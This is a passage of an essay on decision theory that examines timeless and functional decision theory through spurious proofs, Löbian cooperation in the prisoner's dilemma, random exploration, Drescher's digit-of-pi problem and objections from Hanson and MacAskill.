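The essay concludes that the agent wouldn't "really" get a payoff of 0 if it took act 1, even though PA proves the conditional. That seems right, because the zero comes from what the agent's choice would reveal about PA, much as Drescher's agent inferred a high value for A6 by supposing that she chose it.

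Soares and Fallenstein point out another limitation of their procedure, which works when an agent applies it to itself but can fail when it is used to judge what other agents should do. Take a program that always returns "Low", where the payoff is 3 for "High", 2 for "Medium" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program doesn't return "Medium", so it also proves that if the program returns "Medium", the payoff is 3. If the procedure checks "Medium" before "High", it identifies "Medium" as the program's best act. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and one may doubt whether a program that can only return "Low" has any choices. Even so, a general account of the best available act should not recommend "Medium" just because the program provably doesn't return it and the procedure checks it first.

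An agent can do badly even when its proofs about every act are sound. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The person knows that the agent can predict her perfectly, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. It gets $1 and she gets $9 because she knew it could predict her.

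### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also produce good results. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), by Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, considers programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. A proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

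Barasz and colleagues describe such programs in provability logic, a branch of modal logic with a symbol for "it is provable that". Their "modal agents" may refer to an opponent's act only in statements about what is provable. For any two modal agents, exactly one pair of acts is consistent, and a computer can find it without an oracle. The computer works out the acts in stages, treating a statement as "provable" if it was true at every earlier stage. Everything counts as provable at stage 0 because no stage comes before it. The acts eventually stop changing, and the final ones are those the programs actually take.

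| Stage | FairBot meets FairBot | FairBot meets a program that always defects | Program that cooperates unless it can prove that it will |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 and later | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |

The program in the last column resembles someone who defies every forecast she hears, but its action is definite. It cooperates, though it can't prove that it will.

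Another of their programs, PrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against a program that always cooperates. This is how a TDT agent would treat the same opponents if the argument for TDT works. The programs don't need identical code to cooperate, since only what is provable about their acts matters. These results are exact, but they apply to a small class of problems. Modal agents do not weigh probabilities, and each follows a fixed rule, chosen by its designer, for when to cooperate.

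### Acting at random now and then

An agent that relies on conditional probabilities has a simpler problem, which is that it can't evaluate the alternatives to an act it is certain it will take. The usual remedy is to have the agent take each act with some small probability ε. If it plays similar games often enough, it can then learn what each act leads to. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a form of the chicken rule for this purpose, in which an agent that becomes too sure of its act takes a different one.

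Uncertainty alone doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left. It might go right if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but it would then be insane, which would have many other bad results. So it expects going right to be a disaster and goes left. All its probabilities are well defined and may even be accurate, but they reflect what going right would be evidence of.

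Deliberate exploration avoids this mistake, because the agent goes right for no reason. But an act may have different results when the agent does it at random than when she does it as a matter of course. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her code. If she steals only very rarely and at random, the theft may pay well, because the interviewer can't foresee it or doesn't mind a rare lapse, but she would never get the job if stealing were her considered choice.

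The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a one-boxer occasionally takes both boxes at random, and the predictor can't foresee when. She learns from these trials that taking both boxes pays more, much as Bell and colleagues' learners did. Once she takes both boxes habitually, the predictor foresees it and leaves out the million. Garrabrant remarks that giving an agent a true source of private randomness in effect lets it follow CDT. Exploration therefore suits a follower of TDT poorly, because she wants to know what would follow from her computation's output, not from a random interruption of it.

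Someone in the same discussion proposed an infinitely small chance of exploring, to keep the probabilities defined without affecting what the agent does. Garrabrant answered with a case in which the agent and a twin with identical code each take $5 or $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let *p* be the agent's probability of taking $10. If she proves that the twins act alike, her expected payoff is 5 + 5p. But a spurious argument might also prove that her twin takes the $5, which would make it 5 − 5p. If she takes the $5 whenever she finds two conflicting formulas, so does her twin, and the spurious argument succeeds. Her protection against proofs about her own act didn't cover proofs about her twin's. The proposer replied that the twins would explore independently, so neither could prove with certainty that they act alike. That blocks this proof, but it relies on the agent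 knowing which parts of the world share her randomness.

### What an ideal agent would know

These repairs try to keep the agent from knowing her own act too soon. The ideal agent in decision theory immediately knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so if she knows her own code and her situation, she knows what she will do. Demski and Garrabrant note, in the version of their essay that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published online, that standard probability theory makes the same assumption. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including truths about the output of the agent's own program.

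This is awkward for TDT, because logical nodes represent uncertainty about calculations, and Yudkowsky says that a logically omniscient agent would never have any. After inspecting both calculators, she would know what each was about to display, and she would need no extra node to explain why the displays agree. The best argument for logical nodes is therefore an argument about limited reasoners. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he thinks that we "do not always have enough computing power to know what we believe".

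The ideal agent also has trouble with self-reference when no predictor is involved. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the usual logics of ideal knowledge, in which the agent knows every theorem, draws every conclusion from what she knows, and, whenever she knows something, knows that she knows it. Once she can also form sentences about her own knowledge, a version of Löb's theorem applies to her, so if she knows "if I know P, then P is true", she knows P. But in these logics, whatever she knows is also true, and she knows this about herself for every P. She therefore knows every P, true or false, which is a contradiction. Similarly, an ideal believer who believes that she believes no contradiction ends up believing one. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid these results.

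This contradiction comes from giving one agent perfect reasoning, perfect self-knowledge and the ability to talk about both. The argument doesn't involve outcomes, so a critic of TDT can't blame the contradiction on outcomes that depend on the agent's mind. Anyone who uses such an agent to test TDT should first check that the agent is possible.

Yudkowsky defends the rule by arguing that the agent can't know her output before she has decided. Only one of the worlds she considers is possible, but she doesn't know which while she deliberates, just as a mathematician doesn't know whether an unproved conjecture is true. She may have a good guess about her choice, but Yudkowsky says she doesn't know it as a logical fact if she admits even the slightest chance that more thought would change her mind. By contrast, he argues, the causal agent considers worlds she can already see are impossible, in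 which she and an accurate simulation of her act differently.

This is a good reply for an agent who has to work out her choice step by step, and the chicken rule turns it into a theorem. If she would defy any proof that she won't take an act, then no sound theory she consults can prove which act she will take. An observer who also assumes that her theory is sound can often prove what she will do. But because her own theory can't, she isn't logically omniscient, so Yudkowsky has given up the ideal agent instead of showing how TDT would work for one.

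An agent who doesn't know at the start what she will do can still reason badly afterwards. The agent in the five-and-ten problem isn't omniscient and begins her search without knowing her choice, but she goes wrong because of what she proves along the way. The agent who fears cosmic rays is never completely certain of her act, and she goes wrong too. Demski and Garrabrant write that logical omniscience "forces the issue", but that rejecting it doesn't make the issue go away. They add that people have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who knows she will take it may have absurd beliefs about what would have to be true for her to take the $5, such as that she had gone blind, but these do no harm because they count against the worse option.

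TDT has another defence, which doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance. Surgery works even for an output the agent is sure she won't produce, so an omniscient agent who has the diagram can still use it. She takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem and one box in Newcomb's, even though she knew all along that she would. But she then considers worlds she knows are impossible, which is what Yudkowsky criticised the causal agent for doing. Under either theory, an ideal agent knowingly considers impossible worlds. In TDT's, her computation has the same wrong output everywhere, while in CDT's it has one output in her head and another in the simulation.

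## Which computation the agent is, and what depends on it

A follower of TDT has to know what else would be different if her computation had a different output. Her copy's act would change, and so would an accurate prediction of her own act, but the weather and her genes would stay the same. Most puzzles make this obvious in the story, but a complete theory would explain how an agent could work it out for herself. Kleene's theorem doesn't help here, because it only gives her a way to refer to her computation.

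### Surgery on a sum

Anyone can wet a pavement with a bucket of water without changing the season, the rain or how slippery wet stone is, so it makes sense to replace one table of probabilities in Pearl's diagram and keep the others. People who disagree about the result can wet the pavement and check.

An arithmetic fact can't be changed on its own in this way. The product of 678 and 987 is 669,186. If it were 669,187, both calculators would show a 7 at the end, which is the only consequence the diagram covers. But 678 is twice 339, so the product is twice 339 × 987, and doubling a whole number never gives an odd one. To keep her supposition, the agent could give up the fact that 678 is twice 339, that 339 × 987 is a whole number, or that doubling gives even numbers. Neither arithmetic nor logic gives her a reason to choose one over the others. Subtracting the true product from the supposed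 one gives 1 = 0, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

An agent's choice raises the same difficulty, because any output that her computation doesn't have is as impossible as a wrong sum.

Some suppositions of this kind do seem to make sense. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of P = NP, the hypothesis that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Computer scientists can describe how encryption on the internet would fail if P equalled NP, and their description would seem just as good after someone proved that P does not equal NP. Yudkowsky gives another example in the discussion of *What Program Are You?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson. Before anyone knew whether the Taniyama conjecture was true, mathematicians agreed that it implied Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement "if 2 = 1, then Fermat's Last Theorem is true"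 is equally valid logically, but no mathematician would have taken the same interest in it. People evidently distinguish between what a false mathematical statement would really lead to and what merely follows from it logically, but it is hard to say what the distinction is.

### Drescher's digit of pi

Gary Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it takes for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if supposing that C has one output or another lets us infer something new about D's output, given what we already know. In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher described a case in which this definition gives the wrong answer.

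Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor runs two programs before the agent arrives. One is a perfect simulation of whether she would take only one box if she saw the million. The other checks whether a particular digit of pi is zero. The digit is so far along that she can't work it out, so she gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor puts the million in the box if exactly one of the two programs returns "yes":

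| On seeing the million, she would | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Empty | Full |
| Take both boxes | Full | Empty |

She arrives and sees the million. She can infer that the digit isn't zero if she takes one box, and that it is zero if she takes both. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on her choice. Suppose she has bet a fortune that it is zero. Under TDT, she should take both boxes to make it zero, although nobody can choose the digits of pi.

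It helps to imagine many players, each with a different digit. About 10% of the digits are zero among players who take one box, and about 10% among players who take both, so the two groups win their bets equally often. They don't see the million equally often. If everyone who finds an empty box takes the $1,000, the averages apart from the bet are

one box on seeing the million: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100

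both boxes on seeing the million: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

Every two-boxer who sees the million also wins her bet, and someone might object that the agent has already seen it. But those players are rare, and their digit was zero to begin with. A player whose digit isn't zero can't join them by taking both boxes, because if she were disposed to do that, she would have found the box empty.

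The mistake resembles EDT's mistake about chewing gum, since the agent acts on a correlation that she can't use. Dai's agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* avoids it by never updating on what it sees, because the agent's output and the digit are unrelated before anyone looks in the box. But it still relies on its "mathematical intuition" for every other question about the consequences of its output.

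Yudkowsky agreed that Drescher had found an unfinished part of TDT, and suggested two repairs. One was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, and so draw a causal diagram of mathematics. This is hard because causation has a direction that ordinary logic lacks. When an earthquake sets off a burglar alarm, you can infer either from the other, but switching off the alarm won't stop the earthquake. In logic, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A". A participant in the discussion of *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* warned that a graph whose arrows were logical consequences would be full of loops, and infinite for most interesting theories. It wouldn't be clear what intervening on such a graph meant.

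Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, which separates what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning from what she learns by looking. She connects her choice with the digit only because she has seen a box of money. The diagram should therefore have arrows from both to the money:

her computation → simulation → million

digit of pi → million

Setting her output changes what is in the box and leaves the digit alone.

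Drescher doubted that anyone could separate the two kinds of knowledge. If a computer proves a theorem and displays the result, the agent learns it by looking at a screen, but surely she should be able to use it. The predictor could also tell her that the laws of physics, applied to the starting state of the universe, lead to a million dollars in this box, which is a mathematical fact she could learn without looking at anything. Drescher also asked why anyone who could tell which mathematical facts depend on others would use that knowledge only to draw arrows, when they could ask directly what would follow from each output. Dai, whose own theory works that way, asked the same question.

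In the same discussion, Yudkowsky tried to state the principle behind his repair. Suppose a predictor tells the agent she will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma as Agent X. The predictor learned this by simulating both of them, and X is a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Yudkowsky thinks she should defect, because the paper would say "Defect" whatever she did. On his proposal, her computation controls X only if someone could discover the connection between them without first computing her choice. If she could compare her code with X's and see, before knowing what either returns, that they must agree, she should cooperate.

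One participant disagreed, arguing that the predictor's statement leaves only two possibilities, both cooperating or both defecting, and that the first has the higher payoff. Another replied that a predictor could just as truthfully tell the agent that her answer will match a certain digit of pi, and this wouldn't let her choose the digit. The reply seems right, but it relies on a sense of what depends on what, which the rule was supposed to supply. Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a bit ad hoc. Drescher pointed out that the agent needs some notion of dependence before she can draw the arrows, so the arrows can't also define dependence.

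Yudkowsky devised a puzzle that he thought should stay unsolvable. An agent has to choose red or green, and learns that a simulation of her, given the same information, chose the wrong colour and was shot. Whichever colour she chooses, she infers that the other was right. The right colour seems to change whenever she changes her mind, although she doesn't believe that she can affect it. Drescher thought that the agent should treat the two colours as equally bad and pick one. Yudkowsky said that it wasn't entirely clear how to reconcile the case with TDT.

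### How much of herself to include

Hanson objects that no physical object implements just one computation, because there are a great many ways to divide any object into a program and the data it runs on. At one extreme, every object runs the same program, the laws of physics, and its particles are the data. At the other, every distinct physical state is its own program with no data. He concludes that an agent might choose as if she controlled every object in the universe, or only her exact present state, and that following TDT could lead to different choices depending on the division.

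The first extreme is less of a problem than it looks, because a computation includes its inputs. The laws of physics applied to the agent's particles are a different computation from the same laws applied to a stone, so she would no more control the stone than one multiplication controls another. But Hanson's question remains for the descriptions in between. If she includes every detail of her brain in the computation, only a perfect copy runs the same one, and she will defect against everyone else in the prisoner's dilemma. If she includes only a few lines of reasoning about payoffs, she may share them with millions of people. In Schwarz's still broader description of FDT, she should consider what would happen if the right choice according to FDT were different, which would change the choice of every follower of FDT who faced her problem.

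Perhaps she should include whatever her choice depends on in the problem at hand. A predictor might not know what she would doodle on a notepad and still be sure that she takes one box, because her reasons are simple. This helps with agents who reason in clear steps. But someone torn about Newcomb's problem, whose choice could depend on her mood or the last argument she heard, has no such compact reasoning for a predictor to copy.

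Yudkowsky answers that the agent doesn't have to choose a description. "This computation" refers only to his formula, not to anything else in her brain, so she only has to work out what follows from each of the formula's possible outputs, by ordinary mathematical reasoning. He compares this to seeing a calculator show 6 for 3 + 3. You could take the result as a fact about 3 + 3, about this type of circuit, or about 2 × 3. You may learn something different about another calculator from each, but if your reasoning is sound, your conclusions won't conflict. An agent who fails to notice that someone else's reasoning is linked to hers will do worse, but she won't contradict herself.

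He adds that the difficulty isn't unique to TDT. An observer who knew part of the code of each player in a prisoner's dilemma, and learned what one of them had chosen, would still have to decide what to infer about the other. Yudkowsky leaves this inference to a "magic module" for reasoning about logical possibilities, a name he uses as a reminder that he doesn't know how to build one. Dai accepted that a general theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty would make Hanson's question unnecessary. Without one, he still wanted to know whether an agent should see herself as controlling both players in a prisoner's dilemma when their programs are similar but not identical.

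Other participants suggested taking the division between program and data as given, just as other theories take an agent's initial probabilities as given. Causal theorists similarly take the list of available acts as given. CDT itself doesn't prevent a player in a prisoner's dilemma from listing all four pairs of acts as her options, but nobody thinks she should. Hanson's critics are right that every theory needs an input of this kind, but it matters more in TDT because the choice between cooperating and defecting can depend entirely on it.

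### An agent who only approximates the formula

Yudkowsky's answer assumes that the agent computes his formula exactly, which no human can do. He asked whether "this computation" should refer to a human's approximation or to the formula she is trying to approximate, and left the question open.

An example shows why neither choice is satisfactory. Suppose a hurried follower of TDT chooses between two options using a shortcut that gives the formula's true answer nine times in ten. Her exact copy uses the same shortcut, so the two always agree, even when they are wrong. If the logical node stands for the exact formula, and each has an independent 10% chance of error, the diagram implies that they agree only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). She gets the right figure, 100%, by letting the node stand for the output of her shortcut.

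But suppose she faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who forecasts her choice by solving the exact formula. Setting the output of her shortcut doesn't change the answer to that formula, just as forcing a calculator to show 5 doesn't change the product. So she will treat the contents of the opaque box as settled and take both boxes. If the exact formula returns "one box", she gets $1,001,000, while a more careful follower of TDT gets $1,000,000. She could draw separate nodes for the formula and the shortcut and set only the second. That is accurate in both cases, but she would then take one box only if the predictor models her mistakes, rather than assuming that she reasons perfectly. How she should act would depend on fine details of the forecasting method that the usual story leaves out.

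### MacAskill's calculators

The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection to FDT in 2019. He imagines a calculator from a foreign country that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the foreign calculator gives the negative of every answer, so the two calculators compute different functions. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function in different notation.

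MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which of these is true. The calculators are two physical processes, and what each computes depends on how people read its symbols. Whether a predictor has run the agent's decision function would then also be a matter of interpretation. FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and both boxes under another.

The objection does apply to Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of subjunctive dependence, on which two systems depend on a function when both compute it. But an agent can manage without the idea of computing the same function. If she learns that an ordinary calculator shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, she can infer that the foreign one shows −7336, whatever its owners take the minus sign to mean. In Newcomb's problem, she needs to know whether the million goes into the box if she returns "one box", but not how to translate the predictor's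 notes.

This is close to Yudkowsky's answer to Hanson and has the same drawback. An agent who relies on inference has to explain why she may infer a foreign calculator's display from a sum but may not treat her choice as controlling a digit of pi. One difference is that people can type other sums into the calculator and find that it follows the same rule each time, whereas the digit of pi has no input to vary. Such tests give good evidence about machines that take many inputs, but the evidence comes from computations other than the one the agent is about to perform.

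### Ways of supplying the dependence

In most discussions of TDT, a person draws the diagram by hand. Soares and Fallenstein show how much she contributes. Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. The opponent does whatever the agent does 80% of the time, and the opposite otherwise. The expected payoffs are

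cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

so she should cooperate. An agent that could recognise only exact copies of its algorithm would leave out the arrow to this opponent and defect. To draw the right diagram, it would need one arrow to the opponent from its own algorithm and another from a source of randomness. A reader can do this easily because the description of the problem gives the answer away. An agent who has to work from the opponent's code might find it in an unfamiliar programming language, or deliberately scrambled.

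Even an agent with all the right nodes also has to know how the others respond when she changes the value of one logical node. A program that refers to her output clearly changes with it, but it is much less clear what happens to an algorithm that merely correlates with hers, or to someone predicting her from a rough model.

Causal theorists face part of this problem too. Soares and Fallenstein note that somebody has to decide which collection of transistors or neurons counts as the agent's act, which becomes difficult if the agent runs on several machines at once. Yudkowsky complained in his reply to Hanson that in James Joyce's book on CDT, the probabilities for what each act would cause arrive like "manna from heaven". The complaint is fair, but causal theorists can at least use Pearl's methods to find physical causes.

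Another proposal replaces surgery with conditional probability. The agent would assign probabilities to her possible outputs, as she does to an unknown digit, and calculate her expected utility given each one. Like EDT, this method can't evaluate an output that she is certain she won't produce. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would have to break for such an output to occur, and how that would affect other logical statements. They aren't sure these questions have answers. Conditioning doesn't solve Drescher's problem even when the agent is uncertain of her output, because the digit of pi is certain to be zero given that she has seen the million and takes both boxes.

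An advantage of proof search is that the agent never needs to locate herself in the world. The programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* can cooperate without identical code, so their cooperation doesn't depend on answering Hanson or MacAskill. But random events, like spurious proofs, cause trouble for proof search. If the opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time does so at random, neither act provably leads to a definite outcome. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure then returns the first act in alphabetical order, so it would cooperate only because C comes before D.

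*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers no method for finding logical dependence, but it gives the clearest statement of what FDT needs. In a mechanised graph, each ordinary variable has a partner, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the agent's act is her decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the rule affects the winnings in two ways:

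rule → act → winnings

rule → forecast → winnings

A functional agent sets the rule that produces its act, whereas a causal agent sets the act itself. In Newcomb's problem, both can read the arrows in their graphs as ordinary physical causation, because the predictor examined an agent who already had the rule.

The prisoner's dilemma against a twin is different. Suppose both players run the same source code, compiled into a working program on each of two machines. Setting the agent's rule could mean changing the program on her own machine, which would leave her twin unchanged, or changing what the source code compiles to everywhere, which would change her twin too. An engineer could make the first change. FDT relies on the second, which is an intervention on a logical variable.

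The paper treats this as separate from the question of whether an agent updates on what she observes before choosing. Combining the two distinctions gives six theories:

| | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| EDT without updating | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
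| CDT without updating | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

A causal agent who sets her rule and ignores her observations takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem. She differs from a functional agent only in the twin problem, so only that problem, of the three, requires belief in logical dependence. A causal theorist could accept the table and still refuse to set her rule instead of her act, because the predictor has finished examining her rule by the time she chooses.

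The six theories also need different kinds of evidence. An evidential agent can learn all she needs by watching similar agents choose and recording what happens to them. A causal agent needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way no predictor in the problem could foresee. A causal agent who sets her rule needs one that assigns rules at random. No experimenter can assign a new output to a mathematical function. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, FDT therefore has an "epistemic problem", because nobody can say, even in principle, how its followers could find out what they need to know. The paper concludes that they would need something like a formal theory of logical causality. Yudkowsky and Soares had already acknowledged this gap.

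The paper suggests that EDT without updating is probably an adequate substitute, since it requires only observation and seems to differ from FDT only on problems that philosophers consider questionable, such as the smoking lesion. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 also use evidential reasoning, and need no separate account of what depends on their computations. This approach is attractive for an engineer, but someone who adopted TDT because it tells her both to take one box and to chew the gum would lose the second half of her reason.

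### Trying the other act

Yudkowsky gives two arguments that the timeless way of imagining alternatives is correct, even though nobody can yet define it in general. The first is that an agent can test it by trying the other act. A causal agent who is about to take both boxes believes the opaque box is empty and that taking it alone would leave her with nothing. If she tries taking one box, she finds a million dollars. A timeless agent who usually takes one box expects only $1,000 from taking both, and gets that if she tries it.

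As with random exploration, the result depends on whether the predictor sees the experiment coming. Suppose that the agent normally takes both boxes and that the predictor is right 90% of the time about what she normally does. Her average winnings from a long series of trials would be:

| | Trials of one box | Trials of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor foresees which act she tries | $900,000 | $101,000 |
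| Predictor expects her usual choice | $100,000 | $101,000 |

The first row agrees with TDT and the second with CDT. Defenders of TDT can say that the first row is more relevant, because the predictor can foresee how a deliberating agent will choose. Causal theorists can answer that the second row is the proper experiment, because it is the only one in which the act varies while everything before it stays the same.

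More trials can't settle this, because the question is what would have happened on one particular occasion if the agent had chosen differently, and she makes only one choice on each occasion. Yudkowsky concedes that this makes the counterfactuals of EDT, CDT and TDT unfalsifiable. The trials show how agents who make each choice fare, which two-boxers never disputed.

Yudkowsky's second argument is that a timeless agent uses the same diagram for herself as for everyone else. When she watches someone else play, she expects that player's choice to match the forecast. She expects the same of her own choice when she considers her options, whereas a causal agent treats her own choice as independent of the forecast.

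A causal theorist can reply that she also uses one diagram, so using the same diagram for everyone doesn't determine where to cut it. Pearl's method has separate operations for seeing and doing, and both apply to the same diagram. Someone who empties a bucket onto the pavement can use the same diagram of rain and wet pavement as someone who only sees that the pavement is wet.

The timeless agent also has to treat herself as a special case. If she sees that a machine with the same workings as hers has chosen one act over another, she can conclude that the chosen act is better. As Drescher's example of the numbered acts showed, she must not conclude this when she merely supposes that she will choose the act, but she must still conclude that her copies will choose it. In his reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested two ways to allow one inference and block the other. She could keep deductions about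 physical machines separate from deductions within her own decision process. Or she could order logical deductions as causes and effects are ordered, with "this act is better" before "I choose this act", so that surgery on the second statement does not change the first.
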